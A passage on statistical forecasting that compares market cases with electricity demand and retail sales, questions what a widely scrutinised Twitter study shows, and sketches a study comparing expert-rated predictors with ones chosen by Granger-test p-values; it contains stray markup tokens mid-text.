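Both cases also come from markets, where traders tend to exploit a predictable pattern until it disappears. Subject knowledge may be more useful for forecasting electricity demand or shop sales, where relations can last longer and experts often know the mechanism well. The Twitter study attracted scrutiny because its claim was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary screen goes wrong. In a better study, experts would rate a long list of candidate predictors before anyone ran a Granger test, and researchers would then compare forecasts from predictors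 chosen by the ratings, by the p-values and by both.
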